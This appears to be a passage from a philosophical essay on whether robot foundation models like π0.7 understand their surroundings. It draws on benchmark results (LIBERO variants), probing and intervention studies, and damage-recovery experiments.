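Watching a robot succeed doesn't show how much the words contribute. If a counter always holds one cup and the robot has always picked it up, the robot can ignore the instruction and still succeed. Ai and colleagues say that models often ignore language in scenes where the training data always show the same behaviour. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, reviewed 105 papers on robots and other embodied agents that use language. They point out that researchers may credit language with an improvement that came from better perception or more robot data. Researchers in 85 of the papers made a comparison that separated the claimed contribution of language from its main rival explanation. The system revised a later action because of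 the outcome of an earlier one in only 30 of the papers. Even when words affect movement, as Wulff and Cangelosi found when they swapped "left" and "right", the system may be misinterpreting them.

### A racing drone and a robot's elbow

A racing drone that learns by reinforcement learning alone might start with random movements in a simulator, gain a point for each metre it gets closer to the next gate, and lose 10 points if it crashes. It receives no captions or demonstrations, so any state it develops for gates comes from its own attempts. That state is earned in a fuller sense than the espresso robot's state for cups. But an engineer still wrote the scoring rule, as with the turntable that learned. A controller can therefore depend on people much less for its meanings than the espresso robot does, but just as much for its goals.

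Because the drone works without language, nobody can ask it to fly the course backwards unless an engineer has trained it to accept such requests, whereas people can ask π0.7 to do things that its makers never deliberately recorded.

For a feedback loop that engineers design by hand, we can look inside π0.7's own robots. The network only says what angle a joint should have, and a simple device called a PD controller drives the joint there. In its usual form, with a target that isn't moving, it works like this:

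effort = P × (target − angle) − D × speed

If the target is 30 degrees, the joint is at 28 and P is 5, the first part gives a push of 10. If the joint is already turning towards the target at 4 degrees per second and D is 1, the second part reduces the push to 6, which helps keep the arm from overshooting. The loop does not learn. Engineers choose P and D, and the network supplies the target, so the loop is like a thermostat whose temperature setting comes from a network.

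The network's instructions can also come from another network. Ai and colleagues wanted a robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. Simply asking it to do so didn't work, so a person coached it with step-by-step instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then used records of this kind of coaching to train a higher-level network that gives the instructions instead of the person.

Di Paolo and Iizuka's simulated agent also had a component that replaced an outside signal, and they denied that this made the agent self-determining. By the same argument, the higher-level network doesn't make the robot's goals its own. But their circuit chose between catching and avoiding regardless of which shape was falling, while the higher-level network chooses the next step based on what the cameras show, the overall task and the steps already taken. The robot's present surroundings therefore don't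 fully determine what it does, so it may be autonomous in Degenaar and O'Regan's weaker sense.

### Five verdicts on the espresso robot

O'Regan and Noë would look for mastery, and the robot seems to have it. Its wrist cameras move with its grippers, so the image of a cup shifts and grows as a gripper approaches. To grasp the cup, the robot has to allow for these changes. Amin and colleagues happen to use the same word when they say that such models, like people, "need to practice a skill to achieve mastery". Degenaar and O'Regan would add that the robot can use its abilities in many more ways than a missile can. If we replaced the live pictures with a recording, the robot would lose this mastery, though its arms might go through the right motions for a while.

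Searle would say that the robot's controller only manipulates symbols, like the man in his Chinese room, with numbers coming in from cameras and joint angles going out. The web training would only add more symbols, as would the note about picking up the coffee cup that the model writes for itself. No new program or sensor would change Searle's verdict. He would require something with the causal powers of a brain, while Bishop and Nasuto would require a metabolism.

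Thompson would ask whether the robot maintains itself. It doesn't, since technicians repair the company's robots, people reset the scene between attempts, and making espresso doesn't help keep the arms in existence. A robot called Axol comes slightly closer. According to Physical Intelligence, it smooths the edges of spacers used in its own assembly, and its maker, Almond, wants it eventually to build itself. But Axol wouldn't fall apart if it stopped doing this work. Thompson's verdict could change if a robot had to keep replacing its own failing parts and responded when replacements ran low.

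Defenders of teleosemantics would look at the robot's training. The state that guides its gripper to a cup exists partly because it correlated with cups, so by Dretske's conditions it probably represents them. Butlin also requires learning that is sensitive to the outcomes of actions. The practice stage seems to provide this, because the model learns by copying movements whose labels reflect their outcomes. Without that stage, the robot might still represent cups but no longer qualify as having a goal. π0.7 is a harder case, because part of what it copies is the older model's practice. Butlin would not call a robot an agent if it had merely copied another robot's choices, though π0.7's quality labels do contain some information about how the attempts turned out. It could therefore be less of an agent than the older model while doing the same jobs about as well.

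Dennett would ask how well we can predict the robot by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If someone moves the cup, we can expect the robot to reach for the new place, because it "wants" to make espresso and "sees" where the cup is. That puts it well above the thermostat on Dennett's scale. One of the company's models now also drives a wheel loader that fills dump trucks, but this does not show that its states could mean almost anything. The model needs new training to do a different job, and that training changes its states, whereas a thermostat needs only new attachments. The robot would rank lower if it could only repeat one fixed routine with one cup, since saying what it wanted would then add nothing to a description of the routine.

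### What researchers ascribe to such systems

Robotics researchers often use "understanding" to mean an ability. Ai and colleagues, for example, say the pictures that π0.7's second network generates bring in "semantic understanding", because they help the robot with unusual requests, such as a request for the object the speaker would use to eat soup. O'Regan and Noë could accept this as practical understanding if the robot uses the ability properly, while Searle could accept every result and still deny that the robot understands the request.

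Even π0.7's ability may be narrower than it looks. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data include a different robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues accept that the model may mainly be "remixing" skills from its training, but they regard that as the essence of this kind of generalisation. Their view is reasonable, since a person who had seen someone put a bottle in an air fryer would also use that experience with a sweet potato.

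Philosophers who ascribe anything to these systems usually ascribe something less than understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some states in recent robot controllers refer to things in the world. Rafiee and Sutton deny that any current AI has norms arising from its own organisation. Both claims could be true of the espresso robot, which could have states that refer to cups without having a stake in what happens to the cups.

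Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, mainly discuss people who write or draw with generative AI, but one of their examples is close to a robot controller. A smart tennis racket adjusts a player's movements as she swings. She may feel that she is simply playing, but the racket anticipates what she is trying to do and alters it. They call the racket a source of "purpose-*structured*" interventions, a phrase that seems deliberately weaker than "purposeful". When AI takes part in someone's creative work in this way, they treat its contributions as part of that person's own intentional activity.

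Coaching a robot through the air-fryer task has something in common with this. The coach intends to cook a sweet potato and chooses each step, while the robot works out how to move, so we might treat the whole process as the coach's action. This is harder to say once the higher-level network replaces the coach, because someone still asked for the sweet potato but nobody intends the individual steps.

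## What tests show about current robots' grasp of their surroundings

The espresso robot seems to have mastery in O'Regan and Noë's sense. But a robot that had made espresso at the same counter a thousand times might succeed by repeating movements that worked there before. We can't tell which it is doing from its successes alone, so we have to change something and see whether the robot adjusts.

Many researchers test robot models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks from 2023 in which a robot arm, for example, puts groceries in a basket or a bowl on a stove. The standard test has 40 tasks in four groups of ten. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models trained on these same tasks, with only tiny differences in where the objects start. The best models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

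### Moving the camera and the objects

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change to these tasks, which produced 10,030 new versions. The table gives success rates for two of the models they tested, π0 (an early Physical Intelligence model) and OpenVLA-OFT (an improved version of an open-source model), and for ME-U0, the model that *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) introduces:

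| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ME-U0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| View of the outside camera | 13.8% | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 6.0% | 31.9% | 75.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 79.5% | 90.4% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| All 10,030 changed tasks | 53.6% | 69.6% | 82.5% |

The newer model does better in every row, but moving the camera still lowers its score by nearly 30 points. Other recent results are similar. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded at 96.75 per cent of the standard tasks, but at only 65.7 per cent (1,050 of 1,599) with a new camera view and 60.8 per cent (942 of 1,550) with a new starting pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent over all the changed tasks, and that changes of viewpoint are hard for its model too. One model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action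 Models* (2026) drops from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent when the camera moves.

Training can remove a particular weakness without removing others. After Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 further recordings from varied scenes, it succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time when the camera was moved, but still only 30.3 per cent of the time when the robot started in a new pose.

Moving the camera changes the sensorimotor contingencies. A gripper movement that used to shift the gripper's image to the left may now shift it upwards. A robot that fails after the camera is moved may therefore have mastered the relations between movement and image for one view but not for another. Moving an object is a better test of mastery because the camera and arm stay the same, so the robot only has to use the relations it is supposed to have mastered.

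Zhou and colleagues ran this test with 50 attempts at each task. When they moved the object by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. π0.5 sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. When the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing the robot was supposed to fetch, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six models on five tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another. It recorded where the gripper first closed, which tells us more about a failure than a success rate does. Five of the models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had stood during training, although a different object was there now. π0.5 usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. Most of these robots seem not to have been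 tracking the object, much as a missile would not be tracking if it flew to where the last aircraft had been.

### Does the robot follow the words?

OpenVLA-OFT does fairly well when researchers reword its instructions, but this may not mean that it understands them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success on tasks such as putting groceries in the basket hardly changed, and it did much worse only on the group of long tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that a model told "fdsgfdsgsd" still fetched the salad dressing, apparently because the scene was enough to set off the movement.

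Fei and colleagues then asked the robots for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the original object.

According to *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0 and π0.5 reliably respond to a new request, but they move to where the named object stood in training instead of where it is now. Suppose the milk always stood at the back of the table in training, and now stands at the front of a scene in which the robot learned to fetch something else. If someone asks for the milk, the arm goes to the back.

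This resembles the puzzle about the frog, whose state might mean "fly" or "small dark thing" because the two coincided in its pond. In the robot's training, "milk" coincided with both a carton and a place. When the carton is somewhere else in the experiment, the arm usually still goes to the old place.

Words can also disrupt a robot that can often work without them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models under 22 kinds of change, with 13,200 changed episodes for each model. Success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. When one change added competing content to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 2 of 600 episodes, although Fei and colleagues had found that it could do many of the tasks without any instruction.

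Some newer models do much better when the request or the positions change. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares its own model, over 2,000 episodes for each kind of change, with a version of π0.5 trained further on LIBERO:

| What changed | π0.5 | New reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| The task, in the same scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| The positions of the objects | 20.8% | 57.5% |
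| The wording only | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| The look of the objects | 96.0% | 60.2% |

π0.5 almost always fails when repeating a familiar movement would be wrong. It does better than the reasoning model in the last two rows, but a robot can pass both of those tests by repeating a familiar movement, so those results alone don't show that π0.5 has the better grasp of its surroundings. The reasoning model is less reliable in familiar scenes, but its performance drops much less when the scenes change.

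Other systems have made similar gains. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45 per cent success when the task and positions change, against 11 per cent for π0.5, in 800 episodes. When only positions change, *RageVLA* (2026) reports 59 per cent against 21. The system in *ASPIRE* (2026), which discovers skills with the help of the language model Claude Opus 4.6, succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the new task is to fetch a different grocery, but only 45 per cent on a more varied group of tasks that includes opening drawers and turning on a stove. So robots that learn can become less reliant on familiar places, though most of these systems still fail often.

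### People fail in unfamiliar conditions too

Failures like these count against the claim that a robot has perceptual capacities in Degenaar and O'Regan's sense, meaning capacities it could use in a wide range of situations. But people also fail when conditions change. Someone who has moved house may reach for the light switch where the old one was, and someone steering a boat with a tiller for the first time will probably turn the wrong way. We don't conclude from these mistakes that they have no practical grasp of switches or steering.

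The comparison may also be unfair to the robots. A person who had to work a mechanical arm using only pictures from an oddly placed camera would do badly at first. Researchers score the models in these tests without letting them practise with the new camera. The models have also usually had extra training on a small set of scenes, which may encourage habits they wouldn't otherwise have.

This reply is convincing about moved cameras but less so about the milk, which is in plain view and which the robot has fetched many times. A person might start to reach for the old place out of habit, but she would usually see the milk and change direction. When her hand meets a bare wall, she looks for the switch. Zhou and colleagues think the robots never check whether the object is there before they reach for it. If so, the robots lack the checking that lets people correct the same first mistake.

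### Reading a robot's inner activity

When π0.5 reaches for milk in the wrong place, it may have failed to locate the milk, or it may have located it without using the result. To find out which, researchers have to look inside the network. They often use a **probe**, a simple formula they fit to predict a fact about the scene from the network's activity. For example, a probe might estimate an object's position in centimetres as twice the activity of one unit, minus half the activity of another, plus 10. If the formula also works for scenes the researchers didn't use to fit it, the activity contains information about the object's position.

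Probes can be misleading when two things vary together. If the gripper is always 10 centimetres to the left of the cup, a probe can locate the cup by reading the gripper's position and adding 10, even if the network has no information about the cup. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this by moving the simulated arm and the object separately, so that their positions vary almost independently. Its probes could still read both positions. A single probe could read the direction from gripper to target across the whole workspace, but distance required one probe for close range and another for longer range. The network's activity also fell into four separate regions, one for each of four task phases, arranged in the order the phases occur.

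In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects of actions in OpenVLA's activity. They described each state of the scene with a list of numbers and measured the change between states by subtracting each list from the next. Probes recovered this change better from OpenVLA's activity than from the descriptions of the scene alone. Molinari and colleagues conclude that the network has an internal world model, and they found hints that it develops during training.

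This conclusion may be too strong. A network that is about to move the gripper left must contain some information about the coming change, because its own command will cause most of that change. A world model, as Richens and colleagues define it, also covers actions the agent doesn't take. To find one in OpenVLA, we would need to check whether the network also contains information about what would have happened if it had moved the gripper right.

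### Changing the activity

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. Suppose the turntable that follows a lamp has a spare circuit that records the lamp's offset but isn't connected to the motor. A probe could read the offset from either circuit equally well. Changing the number in the spare circuit from 60 to −60 doesn't affect the table, but the same change in the main circuit makes it turn 3 degrees to the left instead of the right. Altering the activity is therefore better evidence than reading it, because it shows what information the device uses.

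*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that only an intervention can establish that information affects what a robot model does. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions given to two robot models and compared how much the models' activity changed with how much each part of that activity affected the movement. For words such as "left" and "right", the two measures did not match in GR00T N1.7, so the size of a change in activity wasn't a reliable guide to its effect on the movement.

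*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes what a more precise experiment should show. Researchers run a model twice on the same picture, asking first for the milk and then for the soup. They copy the model's activity at the word "soup" into the run in which they asked for the milk. If that activity determines which object the model selects, the arm should go to the soup. If they instead copy activity from a picture in which the milk stands elsewhere, the arm should go to where the milk stands in that other picture. If the soup in the picture has moved from its usual place, this kind of experiment could also show whether the word "soup" makes the model select the soup itself or the place where it usually stands.

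*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* describes experiments that altered groups of units the researchers associated with words such as "slow" and "fast". The simulated tests covered ten long tasks, each run ten times per setting. Strengthening "fast" units made the gripper move about 28 per cent further, on average, than strengthening "slow" ones.

They also tried this with a real arm that carried a toy penguin to a basket. Strengthening the "low" units gave the lowest paths over ten runs and had more effect than adding the word "low" to the request. Strengthening randomly chosen units made little difference, so the arm wasn't just reacting to a disturbance. But strengthening the "high" units also made little difference. In a similar test with "slow" and "fast", the arm carried out the normal commands while the researchers compared the commands that each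 altered network would have sent. Only strengthening the "slow" units clearly worked.

Half of the predictions for the real arm held, which is decent evidence that some of the activity associated with a word helps control the movement the word describes. A defender of Dretske could use this evidence, because his account requires an inner state to cause a movement. But changing the number in the turntable's main circuit also changes the turntable's movement as predicted, and we can't tell from that whether the number is about the lamp, or by whose standard the movement is right.

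### Weak joints, bent arms and missing legs

Researchers can also change the robot's body rather than the scene. In 2006, Josh Bongard and his colleagues gave a four-legged robot a **self-model**, a model of its own body that predicts the effects of its movements. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes what happened when the robot lost part or all of a leg. Its predictions no longer matched its sensor readings, so it tried out movements and kept the versions of the self-model that best predicted the results. It then used the new self-model to find another way to walk.

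Later robots learn such models with cameras:

- In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), a robot compares its model's error now with the error before, and takes a large increase as a sign of damage. It then searches for the change in its body that would explain what the cameras show.
- In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), researchers replaced a walking robot's right hind leg with a damaged one. The robot estimated its actual movement from its own camera, corrected its self-model until the predictions matched, and walked forward with the damaged leg.
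- In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), researchers bent a part of a robot arm and retrained its self-model on new data. They measured its recovery by how closely the predicted shape matched the real arm, so this result is about prediction and not success at a task.

A damaged robot can instead adjust its controller directly, without first working out what has happened to its body. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) says that self-models can cope with larger changes, because direct methods often assume that the robot still behaves much as it did before the damage.

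After being damaged, the robots with self-models learn for themselves how their movements now affect their sensors, like the engineers with the scrambled control panel. This is better evidence of practical understanding than any number of successes with an undamaged body.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, bring a similar idea to current robot models. Suppose the network commands a movement of 10 millimetres but a weak joint moves the gripper only 5. A second network, trained on the healthy robot, works out that the healthy robot would have made this movement in response to a command of 5. From several such pairs, the program fits

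v = a·x + b

where x is the command it sent and v is the command that the healthy robot would have needed. Here a is 0.5 and b is 0. To get the 10 millimetres that the network planned, the program now sends (10 − 0)/0.5, or 20. It also considers the possibility that nothing has changed, and gives more weight to whichever explanation predicts the next movements better. This keeps it from overreacting to random jolts.

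Zhang and colleagues tested five models in simulation with eleven changes, including weak joints, delays and hidden loads, in 4,400 episodes for each model. A program that corrected the models' commands raised average success from 27.8 to 62.9 per cent. In a comparison that used 400 episodes, one of the models, Cosmos Policy, succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time with normal objects and 58 per cent when the objects were 100 times heavier but looked the same. With the program, its success with the heavier objects rose to 76.5 per cent. When nothing had changed, the program lowered the models' success rates by at most 4 percentage points.

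Zhang and colleagues did not change the robot models in these tests, so the models themselves learned nothing. Without help, the models failed nearly three times out of four. If anything here grasps the changed body, it is the whole system, including the added program.

None of the eleven changes reversed the controls, although the formula allows it (*a* = −1). *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by rotating the direction of every command by 2 to 25 degrees without changing the camera images. Over 10,000 episodes for each model, π0.5 fell from 96.9 to 75.1 per cent, while a model called X-VLA fell only from 97.6 to 96.8. Extra training on varied pictures, which had helped one model with moved cameras, didn't help it here.

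Cui and colleagues suggest that X-VLA does well because it commands a position to reach instead of a step to take, so it can keep correcting whatever error remains. Suppose a gripper tries to cover half the remaining distance at each step. If its steps are 25 degrees off, about 59 per cent of the distance remains after each one, instead of 50, and the gripper still reaches its target. If they are 180 degrees off, the distance grows by half each time, as it did for the turntable with reversed wiring. A robot can therefore cope with a moderate rotation through ordinary feedback, but with fully reversed controls it would have to discover the reversal. Di Paolo's simulated robots recovered from swapped sensors, but X-VLA's result doesn't show that it could do the same.

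Tests have given conflicting results on how much these models rely on their joint sensors. Cui and colleagues added errors of up to 50 millimetres to the reported position of the hand, and the success rate did not fall, which suggests that the models locate the arm from camera images. When Chen and colleagues added errors to the hand's reported position, the models they tested kept on average only 39 per cent of their normal success rate. Both groups tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, so the difference probably comes from how they set up the tests.

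Even recovering from every change would not give a robot a standard of its own. In Zhang and colleagues' program, a movement is correct if it matches what the healthy robot would have done. Bongard's robot looked for a new way of walking because its researchers wanted it to walk. If they had wanted it to lie still, it would not have needed to recover from losing a leg.
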